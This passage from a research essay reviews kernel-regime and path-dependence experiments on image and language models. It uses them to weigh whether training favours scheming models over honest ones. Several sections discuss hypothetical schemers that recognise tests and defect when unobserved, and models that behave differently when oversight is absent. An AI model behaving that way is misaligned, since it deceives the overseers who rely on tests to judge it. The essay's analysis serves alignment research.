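Common training practices weaken the match between networks and their kernels. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, and early stopping together raised the unpooled convolutional network's accuracy from 61 to 76 per cent under the NTK parametrisation, nine points above its kernel. Large learning rates also moved networks away from kernel behaviour. The gap therefore depends on how a network is trained as well as on its architecture.

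### The gaps quoted in the forum debate

In the exchange with Wentworth, interstice quoted results in which networks and their kernels differed in accuracy by about 0.5 percentage points on MNIST, 13 on CIFAR and 18 on a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. These figures match the results in *On the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel of Standard Finite-Width Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (Samarin, Roth and Belius, 2020). Samarin and colleagues trained two image classifiers, LeNet and AlexNet, and compared each with its linearisation. They also widened the networks, by a factor of up to 60 for LeNet and 4 for AlexNet. The last column of the table gives the linearisation's error rate divided by the network's.

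| Network | Data | Network accuracy | Linearised accuracy | Gap in points | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 99.2% | 93.2% | 6.0 | 8.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | MNIST | 99.4% | 98.9% | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 62.5% | 42.3% | 20.2 | 1.5 |
| LeNet, 60 times wider | CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 65.6% | 13.2 | 1.6 |
| AlexNet | ImageNet subset | 53.8% | 35.2% | 18.6 | 1.4 |
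| AlexNet, 4 times wider | ImageNet subset | 57.0% | 39.2% | 17.8 | 1.4 |

The quoted figures are for the widened networks, so they understate the gaps at ordinary widths. In those figures the gap grows steadily with the difficulty of the task, which was part of interstice's argument, but at ordinary widths it is slightly larger on CIFAR-10 than on the ImageNet subset. That subset contained ten kinds of snake and only 500 test images, so each gap measured on it has a sampling error of about 3 points. Measured by the ratio of error rates, the kernel does worst on MNIST, the easiest of the three tasks.

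More seriously, the linearised networks did not fit their training data. At ordinary widths, their training accuracy was 92.9 per cent on MNIST, 42.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 54.7 per cent on the ImageNet subset. LeNet has about 60,000 weights, and a linear model of that size cannot in general match the 500,000 target values given by 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with ten outputs each. Lee and colleagues (2020) had a related problem with their pooled network, whose linearisation learned so slowly that training accuracy was still below 90 per cent after more than ten million steps.

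A linearised network that can't fit the training data may do worse on new images regardless of its inductive bias. The figures from the forum debate are therefore good evidence that these networks were not in the kernel regime, but weak evidence about how the inductive biases differ.

### More data widens the gap

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, measured how fast test error falls as the training set grows. Their main task was to tell dogs from horses in a large set of realistic synthetic images. They trained a convolutional network, its linear kernel model and its infinite-width kernel with the same optimiser and settings, then fitted n^(−β) to each error curve, where n is the number of training images. The table also gives the increase in data needed to halve the error at each β.

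| Model | β | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |
| Infinite-width NTK | 0.213 | 26 times |
| NTK at the network's starting weights | 0.185 | 42 times |

If these trends continue, the network's relative advantage will keep growing as the training set grows. A close match on a small training set, such as the 10,000 images in the main experiments by Mingard and colleagues, may therefore not hold on larger ones. The result was fairly robust to changes in width, learning rate or batch size. The network's β stayed between 0.262 and 0.333, always above the kernel's. Vyas and colleagues claim that such cases exist for realistic data, not that every task behaves this way.

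The same study also found that, with the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first improved its accuracy and then reduced it towards that of the infinite-width kernel. But the network and the kernel become equivalent only when the width is far greater than the number of training examples, and ordinary networks are much narrower than that.

### When the kernel changes

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, studied when in training the fixed kernel fails. They trained a 20-layer image classifier normally up to a chosen point, then replaced it with its linearisation there and continued training. A linearisation taken after three or four passes through the data had at most a third of the error of one taken at the start. After 30 to 90 of the 200 passes, switching to the linearisation barely reduced accuracy. Very small learning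 rates did not remove the early difference, so large steps can't be the whole explanation.

The same early period affected which solution training reached. Fort and colleagues copied partly trained networks and continued training each copy with the data in a different random order. Copies made during the first two or three passes through the data usually ended in separate low-loss regions, with higher loss on the straight line between them. Copies made later ended in the same region and disagreed on fewer test images. This is evidence of path dependence early in training, although image classifiers in separate regions can still behave very similarly.

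Vyas and colleagues found that their network followed its starting kernel for only about 140 batches, or half a pass through the training data. The kernel then improved throughout most of training, without the early burst and later slowdown that Fort and colleagues describe. Part of the disagreement arises because Vyas and colleagues plot error against time on logarithmic axes. Both groups found that a kernel taken from a well-trained network can perform about as well as the network, so kernel regression can describe the result of training, but only with a kernel that training has produced.

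### Feature learning is not always useful

More recent work distinguishes how much a network's features change from how much the change helps. *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks* (Göring, London and colleagues, 2025) defines a network's advantage as the test error of its NTK minus the network's own test error. Mingard and Louis, who argued for the posterior-sampling view, are among the co-authors.

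On CIFAR-10, a wide convolutional network improved at about the same rate as its NTK until the training set reached roughly 10,000 images. On staircase functions, in which simple terms help the network find more complicated ones, the network began to outperform the NTK after about 1,000 examples, and its error was eventually lower by orders of magnitude. The same paper can therefore support opposite views, depending on the task and the amount of data.

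Göring and colleagues also measured how much the kernel changed during training. On CIFAR-10, this measure did not distinguish networks trained on the true labels from those trained on shuffled labels, which contain nothing useful about new images. On staircase functions, the two cases differed once there were about 3,000 examples, but multiplying the network's output by 100 removed the difference without a corresponding change in test error.

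A large change in the kernel therefore does not by itself show that training has found a better function. Critics of the kernel approximation also need to compare the network's predictions with the kernel's. The staircase results make this comparison, but for functions that researchers designed to favor feature learning.

### How much of the gap is due to the optimiser

Sernau (2024) argues in *Infinite Width Models That Work* that the optimiser explains part of the gap between kernel models and trained networks. The usual NTK models training with SGD, but the most successful networks use optimisers such as Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Sernau derived a kernel for a modified version of Adam and tested it in a six-layer transformer trained on web text.

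The experiment changed only the transformer's MLP blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Blocks with the standard NTK did worse than ordinary blocks whose first layer stayed frozen at its random starting weights. Neither kind of block learned features, so feature learning can't explain the difference. The Adam-like kernel closely tracked the frozen blocks at a range of widths. Sernau's theory predicts that both should eventually match fully trained blocks, but he left testing this at very large widths to future work. The rest of the transformer was not replaced by a kernel, so the experiment doesn't test a language model with no feature learning.

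The theoretical argument is that an infinitely wide random layer already contains every feature that training could produce, so the output layer can select the useful ones. This concerns which functions the model can represent, not which function training selects from limited data or how many examples training needs. For instance, a fixed kernel can represent the product of any three of 1,000 inputs, but it needs tens of millions of examples to learn a typical product of this kind. Vyas and colleagues used the same optimiser for networks and kernels, so the optimiser can't explain their results either.

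### Pretraining breaks the theory's conditions

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on smaller datasets. Pretraining departs from the conditions of the NTK theorems in several ways, some more serious than others.

The amount of data is probably the largest problem. The theorems fix the number of examples while the width goes to infinity. A model with 10,000 units per layer trained on a trillion tokens has 100 million tokens per unit of width. Neighbouring tokens are not independent examples, but even with a generous allowance for this, the model is very far from the limit.

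Language models are also commonly trained on most of their text only once, and their loss stays above zero because text is not perfectly predictable. Neither fact rules out the kernel regime, since the kernel formula gives the output at any stage of training. They are a bigger problem for the definition of P_B(f|S), which keeps only the functions that fit every example. For language, a posterior has to weight functions by how well they predict the text, as singular learning theory does. Hubinger's assumption that the model performs perfectly in training is also an idealisation.

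Samarin and colleagues, among others, object that training with cross-entropy must eventually leave the region where the linearisation is accurate. This objection is weaker for unpredictable text. When several tokens could come next, the best prediction gives each a probability between 0 and 1, so the outputs need not grow without bound.

Adam changes the equation for how the network's output evolves, so the ordinary NTK no longer describes training even if the gradients stay constant, though an adjusted kernel might. Depth may be less of a problem than it seems, since the earlier formula for random ReLU networks gives a relative variance of only 0.05 for 100 layers of 10,000 units each. The formula leaves out attention and the shortcuts between layers that transformers use, so it suggests only that depth needn't make the starting kernel highly random.

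The most direct evidence against a fixed kernel in pretraining is still that developers routinely benefit from reusing pretrained models. Yang and Hu's result on transfer shows that the kernel limit can't explain this benefit.

### Fine-tuning can stay close to a kernel

Fine-tuning may need to change a model only slightly, because the pretrained model already performs many tasks well. In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi and colleagues (2022) tested this idea on 14 language-understanding tasks by comparing actual fine-tuning with the behaviour of a kernel computed from the gradients at the pretrained weights. They also derived a version of the kernel for Adam.

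The fine-tuning used prompts that turn classification into filling in a blank. For a film review, a prompt might add "It was ___" and compare the probabilities of "great" and "terrible". A meaningful prompt often led to kernel behaviour, and the kernel's dynamics described fine-tuning well on the tasks that the kernel could solve. Other tasks did not show kernel behaviour. All the experiments used few training examples and a single model trained to fill in missing words, so they don't establish what happens when a developer fine-tunes a large chatbot on a lot of data.

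The importance of the prompt is consistent with Chizat and colleagues' test for lazy training, in which the linearisation is more accurate when the initial error is smaller. In the one-weight model f(w) = w² − 1, moving the output from 0 to 1 doubled the tangent kernel. If pretraining has already brought the output to 0.9, fine-tuning it to 1 raises the kernel by only about 5 per cent. Fine-tuning is then nearly lazy, although its kernel is almost twice the one before pretraining.

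Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds to it a trainable product BA of two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, a rank of 8 reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to about 66,000. B usually starts at zero and A at random values, so at first the kernel uses random projections of the full gradients. These projections roughly preserve inner products if the rank is large enough. Malladi and colleagues proved a bound on the difference between the LoRA kernel and the kernel for full fine-tuning.

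Work from 2026 gives conditions under which fine-tuning stays close to its linearisation. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, add a penalty of (λ/2)‖θ − θ_0‖² for moving the weights θ away from their pretrained values θ_0. With squared loss and a sufficiently smooth model, they prove that

‖θ_t − θ_0‖ ≤ 2L ‖f_0 − Y‖ (1 − e^(−λt)) / λ,

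where L limits how fast the outputs can change with the weights, and f_0 − Y is the pretrained model's error. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to training time t. With the penalty, it never exceeds 2L‖f_0 − Y‖/λ, but a penalty that is too strong makes the fine-tuned model worse.

Rahimi Afzal and colleagues bound the difference between a fine-tuned model's outputs and those of its linearisation, but the bound grows with training time, so it guarantees little for long runs. They acknowledge that ordinary fine-tuning does not always stay in the kernel regime. Where linearisation was accurate, they found that the kernel's eigenvalues correlated strongly with the performance of models fine-tuned with LoRA. Developers could therefore use the kernel to compare LoRA set-ups before training any of them.

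Other researchers now use the approximation as a tool. *Curvature-Guided LoRA* (2026) starts from the linearisation of a pretrained model and cites earlier experiments to support it. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) describes linearisation as central to task arithmetic, which combines the weight changes from separate fine-tuning runs. Linearisation makes these combinations more predictable, which suggests that ordinary fine-tuning is often not linear enough by itself.

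None of these results settles the case of reinforcement learning, in which the model receives rewards for its own outputs. A small policy-gradient step that rewards one output changes the log-probability of another in proportion to the inner product of the gradients of their log-probabilities, so a tangent kernel still describes the step. But the model's outputs change as it learns, so the kernel-regression formula has no fixed training set. A long run might also change the gradients. This uncertainty matters for scheming because Turner was more worried about systems that developers deliberately train to act autonomously.

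### Pretraining supplies the fine-tuning kernel

Even if fine-tuning is perfectly lazy, its inductive bias differs from that of a random network. In Woodworth and colleagues' linear model with two inputs, for example, training from very small weights left a tangent kernel that gave the second input about 100 times as much weight as the first.

Suppose fine-tuning uses one new example, (1, 1), with a target 0.1 above the model's current output. A kernel with equal weights would raise each coefficient by 0.05. The pretrained kernel raises the first by 0.001 and the second by 0.099. The two inputs are equal in the new example, so this difference comes entirely from pretraining. Fine-tuning changes the kernel by only about 10 per cent, and the linearisation predicts the result accurately.

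In a language model, the corresponding kernel depends on the concepts and associations that pretraining has built into the gradients. Lazy fine-tuning can strengthen or redirect these, but it can't substantially change the features it uses. How common a behaviour is among random networks therefore doesn't directly indicate whether fine-tuning will add it. Predicting this requires knowing how the pretrained model behaves and how easily the behaviour can change under its kernel.

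The same point applies to Belrose and Pope's argument from low-frequency bias. If fine-tuning is lazy, the relevant frequencies are those of the pretrained kernel. Suppose a developer trains the model to behave well on prompts that suggest human oversight. The training will have almost the same effect on prompts that suggest no oversight if the gradients for the two kinds of prompt are nearly parallel and similar in size, but little effect if they are nearly perpendicular. Researchers can compute the inner products of these gradients for an actual model, whereas a kernel calculated for random weights doesn't contain this information.

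## Whether agreement on predictions says which goal is learned

Models with different goals can agree on ordinary test data. Suppose the experiments had all favoured posterior sampling, with SGD and random sampling giving almost the same distribution over labels on that data for both large and small networks. This would largely explain why networks generalise, but it might still be weak evidence about which goal a network learns.

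### Choices between two good answers

Mingard and colleagues compared SGD with the posterior in 2020 to explain why networks generalise at all. They treat how to improve a network that already generalises as a separate question, and accept that second-order differences between SGD and the posterior matter for that question.

Some alignment researchers object that most properties relevant to alignment may depend on these second-order departures. If someone asks a language model a question containing invented words, a strong bias shared by SGD and random sampling can explain why the model replies in English rather than in random characters. But a modest difference between SGD and the posterior could determine whether the model makes up an answer or points out that the question is nonsense, since both replies are fluent. A similar difference may determine whether training produces an honest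 model or a schemer, since both are capable and do well in training.

One reply is that the posterior might put much more probability on one of the two answers, and SGD might usually find the same one. The objection shows only that agreement on digits and clothing doesn't settle the matter, not that the two answers have similar volumes. Mingard and colleagues suggest that the optimiser's effect may be larger in systems with higher error rates. The training data constrain the answer least in situations unlike training, so it makes sense to look for a larger effect there.

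### What a high correlation can hide

The following illustration uses invented numbers. Suppose the logarithms of the posterior probabilities are spread evenly over a range of 30 orders of magnitude. Training multiplies the probability of a random half of the functions by ten and leaves the others alone, after which a common factor makes the total 1 again. In units of powers of ten, the posterior has a variance of 30²/12 = 75, and the distortion adds 1/4. The correlation between the two sets of log-probabilities is therefore

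√(75 / 75.25) = 0.998.

Suppose two functions have equal posterior probability. In half of such cases, training is equally likely to produce either one. In a quarter, it is ten times as likely to produce the first as the second, and in the remaining quarter the reverse is true. Even odds would then become 10 to 1 in half of cases, although a plot of training probability against posterior probability for all the functions would look almost perfect.

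The table repeats the calculation for larger distortions and for a range of six orders of magnitude.

| Training multiplies half the functions by | Correlation, 30 orders of magnitude | Correlation, 6 orders of magnitude | Share of the favoured function in an equal pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.998 | 0.961 | 91% |
| 100 | 0.993 | 0.866 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.985 | 0.756 | 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.945 | 0.500 | 99.9999% |

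A million trained networks can reveal differences in probability of at most about six orders of magnitude, because a function that appears once has an estimated probability of one in a million. The close match that Mingard and colleagues found on MNIST is therefore informative, since typical distortions of a thousandfold would have been obvious. Tenfold distortions would not have been, and the agreement they report is only to within about a factor of ten.

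Their experiments include a case where the correlation is a poor guide. Raising the learning rate for batches of 512 brought the average test error close to that for batches of 128, but weakened the overall correlation between the two distributions. The match improved on the most probable functions, which largely determine the average, and worsened on rare ones.

A defender of the posterior can also answer that goals correspond to large classes of functions, so errors on individual functions would average out. This works if the errors are independent. If each of two classes contains 10,000 functions of equal volume, and training favours a random half of the 20,000 functions by a factor of ten, the odds between the classes typically change by only about 1 per cent. It doesn't work if a few functions dominate each class, or if training favours a property that most members of one class share.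 Peleg and Hein's experiments suggest wide margins as one such property, since SGD favoured them where volume did not.

### Different models that count as one function

The image comparisons have another limitation, which more precise probabilities would not remove. Mingard and colleagues distinguished functions only by their labels on about 100 test inputs, so each recorded function stands for many functions that agree on those inputs but differ on other images. Its volume is the sum of those functions' volumes, and the comparison can't show how training divides its probability among them.

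With Hubinger's image classifier, sorting by colour and sorting by outline give identical labels on test images like those in the training set, so the experiment would record them as one function. The measured agreement between SGD and the posterior would be perfect even if SGD produced only classifiers that sort by colour while the posterior was evenly divided between the two rules.

Other test sets drawn from the same data would not help. Mingard and colleagues tried several and found similar agreement each time. Larger test sets quickly become impractical, because doubling the number of images roughly squares the number of networks they would have to train. Going from 100 images to 200 would raise that number from a million to about 10^12.

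For larger test sets, they suggest estimating the highest probabilities by multiplying results from smaller sets, since errors on different images were roughly independent. This could fail badly on images with the colours swapped. Suppose half of all training runs sort every swapped image by colour and the other half sort every one by outline. Each image then gets the colour answer in half the runs, so multiplying over 100 images would give a probability of 2^−100 that a run sorts them all by colour, when the true probability is 1/2. Two methods could therefore match on each image separately and still produce entirely different kinds of model.

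For colour and shape, adding a single swapped image to the test set would solve this with few extra runs, because it splits each recorded function into at most two. Researchers could then compare SGD with the posterior on the choice that the training data leave open. The result is hard to guess, since even in the two-weight network the two methods agreed on one new input and disagreed on another.

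Schemers are a harder case because researchers would need to include an input on which the schemer would defect. A schemer that recognises tests gives the same answers as an honest model on all of them, so the two would have the same recorded function however many tests there were. Hubinger's definition avoids this problem, since he usually means either settings of the weights or functions over all possible inputs. But the measured agreement between SGD and the posterior doesn't extend to functions defined that way.

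### Five ways to rank the same functions

Arguments from simplicity to scheming depend on a further inference, from a bias towards simple functions to a bias towards simple goals. This inference would be easier to defend if all measures of simplicity ranked solutions in the same order, but their rankings differ even for functions of seven binary digits.

The digits form a binary number n from 0 to 127, and three functions each map them to yes or no. The first returns yes when the leading digit is 1. The second returns yes when n is between 5 and 10, between 20 and 30, between 45 and 61, or above 82. The third, parity, returns yes when an odd number of digits are 1.

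| Function | Lempel-Ziv complexity | Characters in a plain Python expression | Cut-offs along the number line | Hidden units in a simple ReLU network | Yes answers out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading digit | 21 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| Irregular intervals | 52.5 | 36 | 7 | 7 | 79 |
| Parity | 91 | 19 | 85 | 7 | 64 |

Lempel-Ziv complexity makes parity the most complex of the three. Its list of outputs needs 13 words, one more than the target of complexity 84 on which Valle Pérez and colleagues trained their networks. But in Python, parity is about half as long as the interval function, because the language has a built-in way to count characters:

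bin(n).count('1')%2

These two functions are equal in hidden-unit count. For either one, seven ReLU units can produce an output that zigzags across zero seven times, as n increases for the intervals and as the number of 1s increases for parity.

The last column is relevant to the exact theorem about single-neuron networks, which concerns how lopsided a function is, meaning how unevenly its outputs split between yes and no. By that standard the interval function is the simplest of the three, since the other two output yes for exactly half of all inputs. Mingard and colleagues point out that very lopsided functions must have short descriptions, but the converse does not hold.

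None of these columns gives the volume. The simplicity bound sets an upper limit on volume that is lower for parity than for the interval function by a factor of 2^(38.5a), where a is the fitted slope, but upper limits don't determine which volume is larger. For images, Mingard and colleagues use another measure, the share of test images that have a near neighbour with a different label. An honest model and a schemer would get the same score if none of the test images had a near neighbour on which the schemer defected.

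### Simple functions and simple goals

Carlsmith distinguishes several meanings of simplicity in the debate about scheming. "Re-writing simplicity" refers to the length of a program that does what the network does, and "parameter simplicity" to the number of parameters the network uses to do it. He warns against "trivial simplicity", where "simpler" just means "has a higher prior probability". If a thousand people are equally likely to have committed a murder, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog", regardless of how simple any particular man is.

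The hypothesis that training produces a schemer may have a high prior because it covers many models, even if no individual schemer has a short algorithm. Carlsmith thinks that talk of simplicity makes it easy to confuse a set of schemer-like goals with one particular goal in that set.

The experiments with seven-input networks measured volume by sampling weights and complexity by compressing outputs, so the two could have turned out to be unrelated. Goals have no comparable independent measure of simplicity, so the claim that simple goals have large volumes is either an untested prediction or a definition of "simple".

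A bias towards simple functions also doesn't directly apply to a goal, because a goal is only part of what determines a model's outputs. A chess planner that always looks for the winning move has a goal that takes a few words to state, but its list of moves would be hard to compress. A player that always moves the first piece it legally can has no goal, but its list of moves would be easier to compress. An experiment showing that training favours compressible outputs therefore doesn't show whether training favours goals that are short to state.

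### Constants that theory can ignore

Computer scientists often treat the choice of programming language as unimportant because a program in one language can run in another with the help of an interpreter. If the interpreters between two languages take c₁ and c₂ bits, the difference in description length between goals A and B can change by at most

c₁ + c₂

when someone switches languages. This is negligible for objects whose descriptions differ by millions of bits. For goals that differ by a few dozen bits, it can reverse the order, since even a small interpreter may take hundreds of bits.

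In the table of functions, for example, parity is shorter than the intervals when written in Python. In a language that can only compare n with fixed numbers, parity is longer, because it needs 85 cut-offs and the intervals need 7. Someone could add parity to that language with one short definition. In theory the definition adds only a constant to the length, but that constant accounts for the whole reversal.

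Pointers to concepts raise the same problem. Carlsmith imagines a model that stores its concepts in a numbered list, with "pleasure" at position 15 and "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect beauty, at position 125,355. Writing the first number takes about 4 bits, and writing the second takes about 17. If each bit halves the prior probability, the 13-bit difference makes pleasure about 8,000 times as likely as wabi-sabi to become the goal. This ratio depends on the order of the list, which might be different in a model trained mainly on Japanese aesthetics. Carlsmith also sees no clear reason why a concept that takes many parameters to represent should be hard to point at.

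Carlsmith argues that if concepts important in training get short labels, the developers' intended goal and the reward itself would get them too, because both are especially prominent in training. Whether a schemer's goal still had the shortest label would depend on how the particular model stored its concepts.

The simplicity bound adds a separate uncertainty, because the ratio between its ceilings for two functions depends on the slope a, though the constant b cancels. A 40-bit difference in complexity corresponds to a factor of 2^40 between the ceilings if a is 1, but only 2^20 if a is 1/2. A slope fitted to Lempel-Ziv complexity can't be assumed to hold when complexity is measured by the length of a goal in English or Python.

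The best answer to the problem of languages is that the network provides its own language. Its architecture and starting distribution fix the volume of every class of models, with no free constant. This is correct, but someone still has to measure or calculate that volume. Carlsmith also describes "simplicity realism", the view that different measures of simplicity imperfectly track one objective property. He thinks it may have merit but doesn't want to assume it. The three functions offer it some support, because the leading-digit function is simplest or tied for simplest by every measure except lopsidedness. So the measures tend to agree on large differences even where they disagree on small ones.

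### How large a difference in volume would be enough

The strongest reply to the second-order objection also relies on agreement on large differences. If one kind of model has vastly more volume than another, errors in the probabilities, the quirks of SGD and the choice of description language may all matter too little to change the result.

Let R be the volume of the larger class divided by that of the smaller, and let D be the factor by which training shifts the odds towards the smaller class. The odds after training are then R/D to 1 in favour of the larger class. For the larger class to have a probability of at least 99 per cent, R must be at least 99D.

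| Distortion against the larger class | D | Required volume ratio R | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class off by a factor of ten | 10 | 990 | 10 |
| Both classes off by ten, in opposite directions | 100 | 9,900 | 13.3 |
| As in the experiment with noisy labels | 440 | About 44,000 | 15.4 |
| A million | 1,000,000 | 99 million | 26.6 |

The figure of 440 comes from Mingard and colleagues' results for noisy labels. The odds of ending outside the set of functions that both methods found were about 1 to 142 under the posterior and 3.1 to 1 under training. Because this set is defined by the results, the shift looks larger than it would for classes chosen in advance. But the shift still shows that a distortion well above a factor of ten can affect a whole class of functions.

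These thresholds apply to a measured volume ratio. If the ratio comes from an argument about description length, any uncertainty in that length adds to the threshold. For example, 20 bits of uncertainty about the programming language raises the noisy-label threshold from 15 bits to 35.

Differences far larger than this certainly exist. Of all the ways to label 100 test images in two classes, only about one in 10^25 makes three mistakes or fewer, yet SGD and sampling from the posterior both usually produce one of these. Accurate labellings must therefore have an average volume at least 80 bits (a factor of 2^80) larger than that of typical labellings. According to Mingard and colleagues, the posterior probabilities of functions that fit the data can vary by hundreds of orders of magnitude. They could not observe how often SGD finds the very rare functions, so the match between SGD and the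 posterior over the full range is a conjecture.

An honest model and a schemer are far more alike than an accurate classifier and a random labelling. They need much the same knowledge and skills, and any parts they share cancel out of the ratio of their volumes. Carlsmith's limit of about 50 bits on what a simpler goal could save is above most of these thresholds, but the extra bits needed for instrumental reasoning must be subtracted from that saving. The remaining difference could be more or less than 15 bits and could favour either model.

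There is also no general upper limit on D. In the small model with weights u and v, gradient descent exactly cancelled a fifty-fold difference in volume. Grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and only much later switches to a rule that also works on new ones, may be a more realistic example. If the rule has a much larger volume than memorisation, random sampling should nearly always find the rule as soon as the network fits the data, but training finds memorisation first. If memorisation has the larger volume, a sampler that kept running should return to memorisation, but the trained network stays with the rule.

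A defender of the Bayesian picture could answer that the weights of small networks move more during training than those of large ones, that tasks with a single good general rule are unusual, or that continued training may add a preference, such as one for small weights, that the simple posterior leaves out. Each of these would explain why the result changes over time. But Mingard and colleagues usually stopped training at the first error-free pass through the data, so in a case of grokking they would have recorded a network that had only memorised its training data.

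## What experiments on language models show about competing solutions

Networks that grok change their solution long after they first fit the data, so the final model can depend on the course of training. Researchers can study this in language models without a limit theorem by training several models on the same data, varying the random seed or an earlier stage of training, and comparing the models on inputs where the possible solutions give different answers. One recent experiment also used measurements to investigate why fine-tuning favors one of two solutions.

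### Eight tests of path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, divide path dependence into eight questions for experiments:

- How much do final models differ between random seeds?
- How much do they differ after small changes to the set-up, such as two laboratories might make?
- Do the differences form a few distinct clusters or a continuous range?
- Does a run stay in its cluster after a small push?
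- Can someone predict the final model by inspecting it halfway through training?
- How much do early interventions, such as a few special examples, change the final model?
- Do circuits (groups of units that carry out one computation) that form early survive to the end?
- Can a formula applied to finished models, such as a count of their components, predict which one training will produce?

In their joint post, Hubinger and his co-author suspected that the answers would be correlated, but did not claim to have shown this, and mostly took no position on what the answers would be. Hubinger had cited the comparison of SGD with random sampling as evidence for low path dependence. In a footnote to the joint post, however, one of the two reports mostly disbelieving the qualitative conclusions people draw from that work.

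The comments contain evidence for both sides. Neel Nanda pointed out that induction heads, circuits that continue a repeated sequence, form at about the same point in training across a range of model sizes. Robert Kirk doubted that one answer would hold for all of machine learning. He thought some training processes clearly depend on the path, and that ruling this out for any process would require showing that two models are equivalent on practically all inputs. Hubinger agreed that path dependence varies and thought developers might be able to change it.

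Another commenter would have bet on "basically no path dependence" for most current architectures, because results replicate so well. A third offered to bet against this, and described a two-layer network with 500 units per layer trained on toy data. Penalising large weights for about the first 100 steps changed the boundary between the classes, and the change lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty ended. The third commenter argued that even if all but one in 10^15 random starts led to the same result, a simple intervention could supply the roughly 50 bits needed to reach a different one. The first commenter agreed, but did not want to call this path dependence, because the path would make no difference in normal training.

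They mostly disagreed about a word, but the two measurements have different implications for the Bayesian picture. Variation between seeds is compatible with posterior sampling, but an effect that persists after the penalty that caused it has ended is not, because P_B(f|S) depends only on the prior and the data.

The table compares posterior sampling with two other accounts of what selects a solution.

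| Account | New random seed | Different earlier training | Same data, stages in another order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior with a random-network prior | Results vary as much as the posterior is spread | Matters only as additional data | Each solution stays equally likely |
| Kernel of pretrained features | Pretraining seed can matter; order of fine-tuning examples matters little | Changes the kernel and the starting outputs | Can change the result |
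| Training path | Can lead to a different solution | Can have effects that later training doesn't undo | Can change the result |

The last two accounts overlap, since the path of pretraining produces the kernel that fine-tuning uses.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) ran an early experiment on random seeds in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They took BERT, a language model from 2018, and fine-tuned the same pretrained model 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

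When two sentences in the training data share most of their words, one usually follows from the other, so a model can do well by checking for shared words. McCoy and colleagues therefore also tested the models on sentence pairs where this shortcut fails. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Random guessing would score 50 per cent on these tests.

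| Test | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples like the training data | 83.6% | 84.8% | 84% |
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Extra prepositional phrase | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Passive sentence turned into the reverse active one | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On ordinary examples, pairs of models chose the same label 93 per cent of the time on average. They disagreed widely only on some of the unusual sentences, since all 100 models failed on the passive ones. Some variation between runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned the smaller BERT model 1,000 times on a different task and found a standard deviation of 0.80 points, of which only 0.21 reflected real differences between the models. Noise of that size can't explain a range from 0 to 66 per cent.

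Later work found that the 100 models form distinct clusters. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), grouping them by accuracy on the unusual sentences gives essentially the same groups as grouping them by the low-loss region of weight space they occupy. This is evidence against lazy fine-tuning, because a linearised model with a convex loss has no barriers between solutions. The path taken during fine-tuning best explains the variation, though a posterior spread over both regions could also produce it.

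One control would be to repeat the runs with a linearised BERT, using the same starting weights for the classifier each time and varying only the order of the examples. The starting weights need to stay the same because they affect the gradients of every lower layer, and so the kernel. If the linearised models varied as much as the ordinary ones, movement between basins would not be needed to explain the result.

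### Different seeds in pretraining

McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if pretraining were repeated too. In studies of ordinary language modelling, results were mostly stable across seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared 50 pretraining runs, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across seeds, apart from a few outliers. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured the KL divergence between the predictions of models trained with different seeds. The predictions first converged sharply, then diverged. Late in training, the predictions of larger models slowly converged again, but those of smaller models never did. Predictions of frequent words converged more reliably than those of rare ones.

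These averages give little information about rare choices. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026), small transformers with nearly the same pretraining loss learned very different things from later fine-tuning. Yang and Park pretrained 278 six-layer transformers that differed only in starting weights and data order. The pretraining data described 5,175 cities through statements such as the distance between two of them, but never gave their coordinates. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each model to calculate the angle between two lines, each joining a pair of cities. In every fine-tuning example, all four cities were in the Americas or all four were elsewhere. The test combined cities from both groups.

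The final pretraining losses fell within a 5 per cent range. The median model scored 89 per cent on new examples of the kind used in fine-tuning. On the mixed examples, accuracy ranged from 7 to 50 per cent, and only 15 models reached 30 per cent. Two of those 15 were among the 27 models with the lowest pretraining loss. Changing the order of the fine-tuning data usually had much less effect than changing the pretraining seed.

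Yang and Park combined the starting weights of ten runs with one another's data orders. A run's original score didn't predict how well its weights or its data order would do in a new combination, so no starting weights or data order were lucky by themselves. The outcome depended on small details of the run, but a developer couldn't have used this to choose good starting weights in advance. Sampling from a spread-out posterior could produce similar results.

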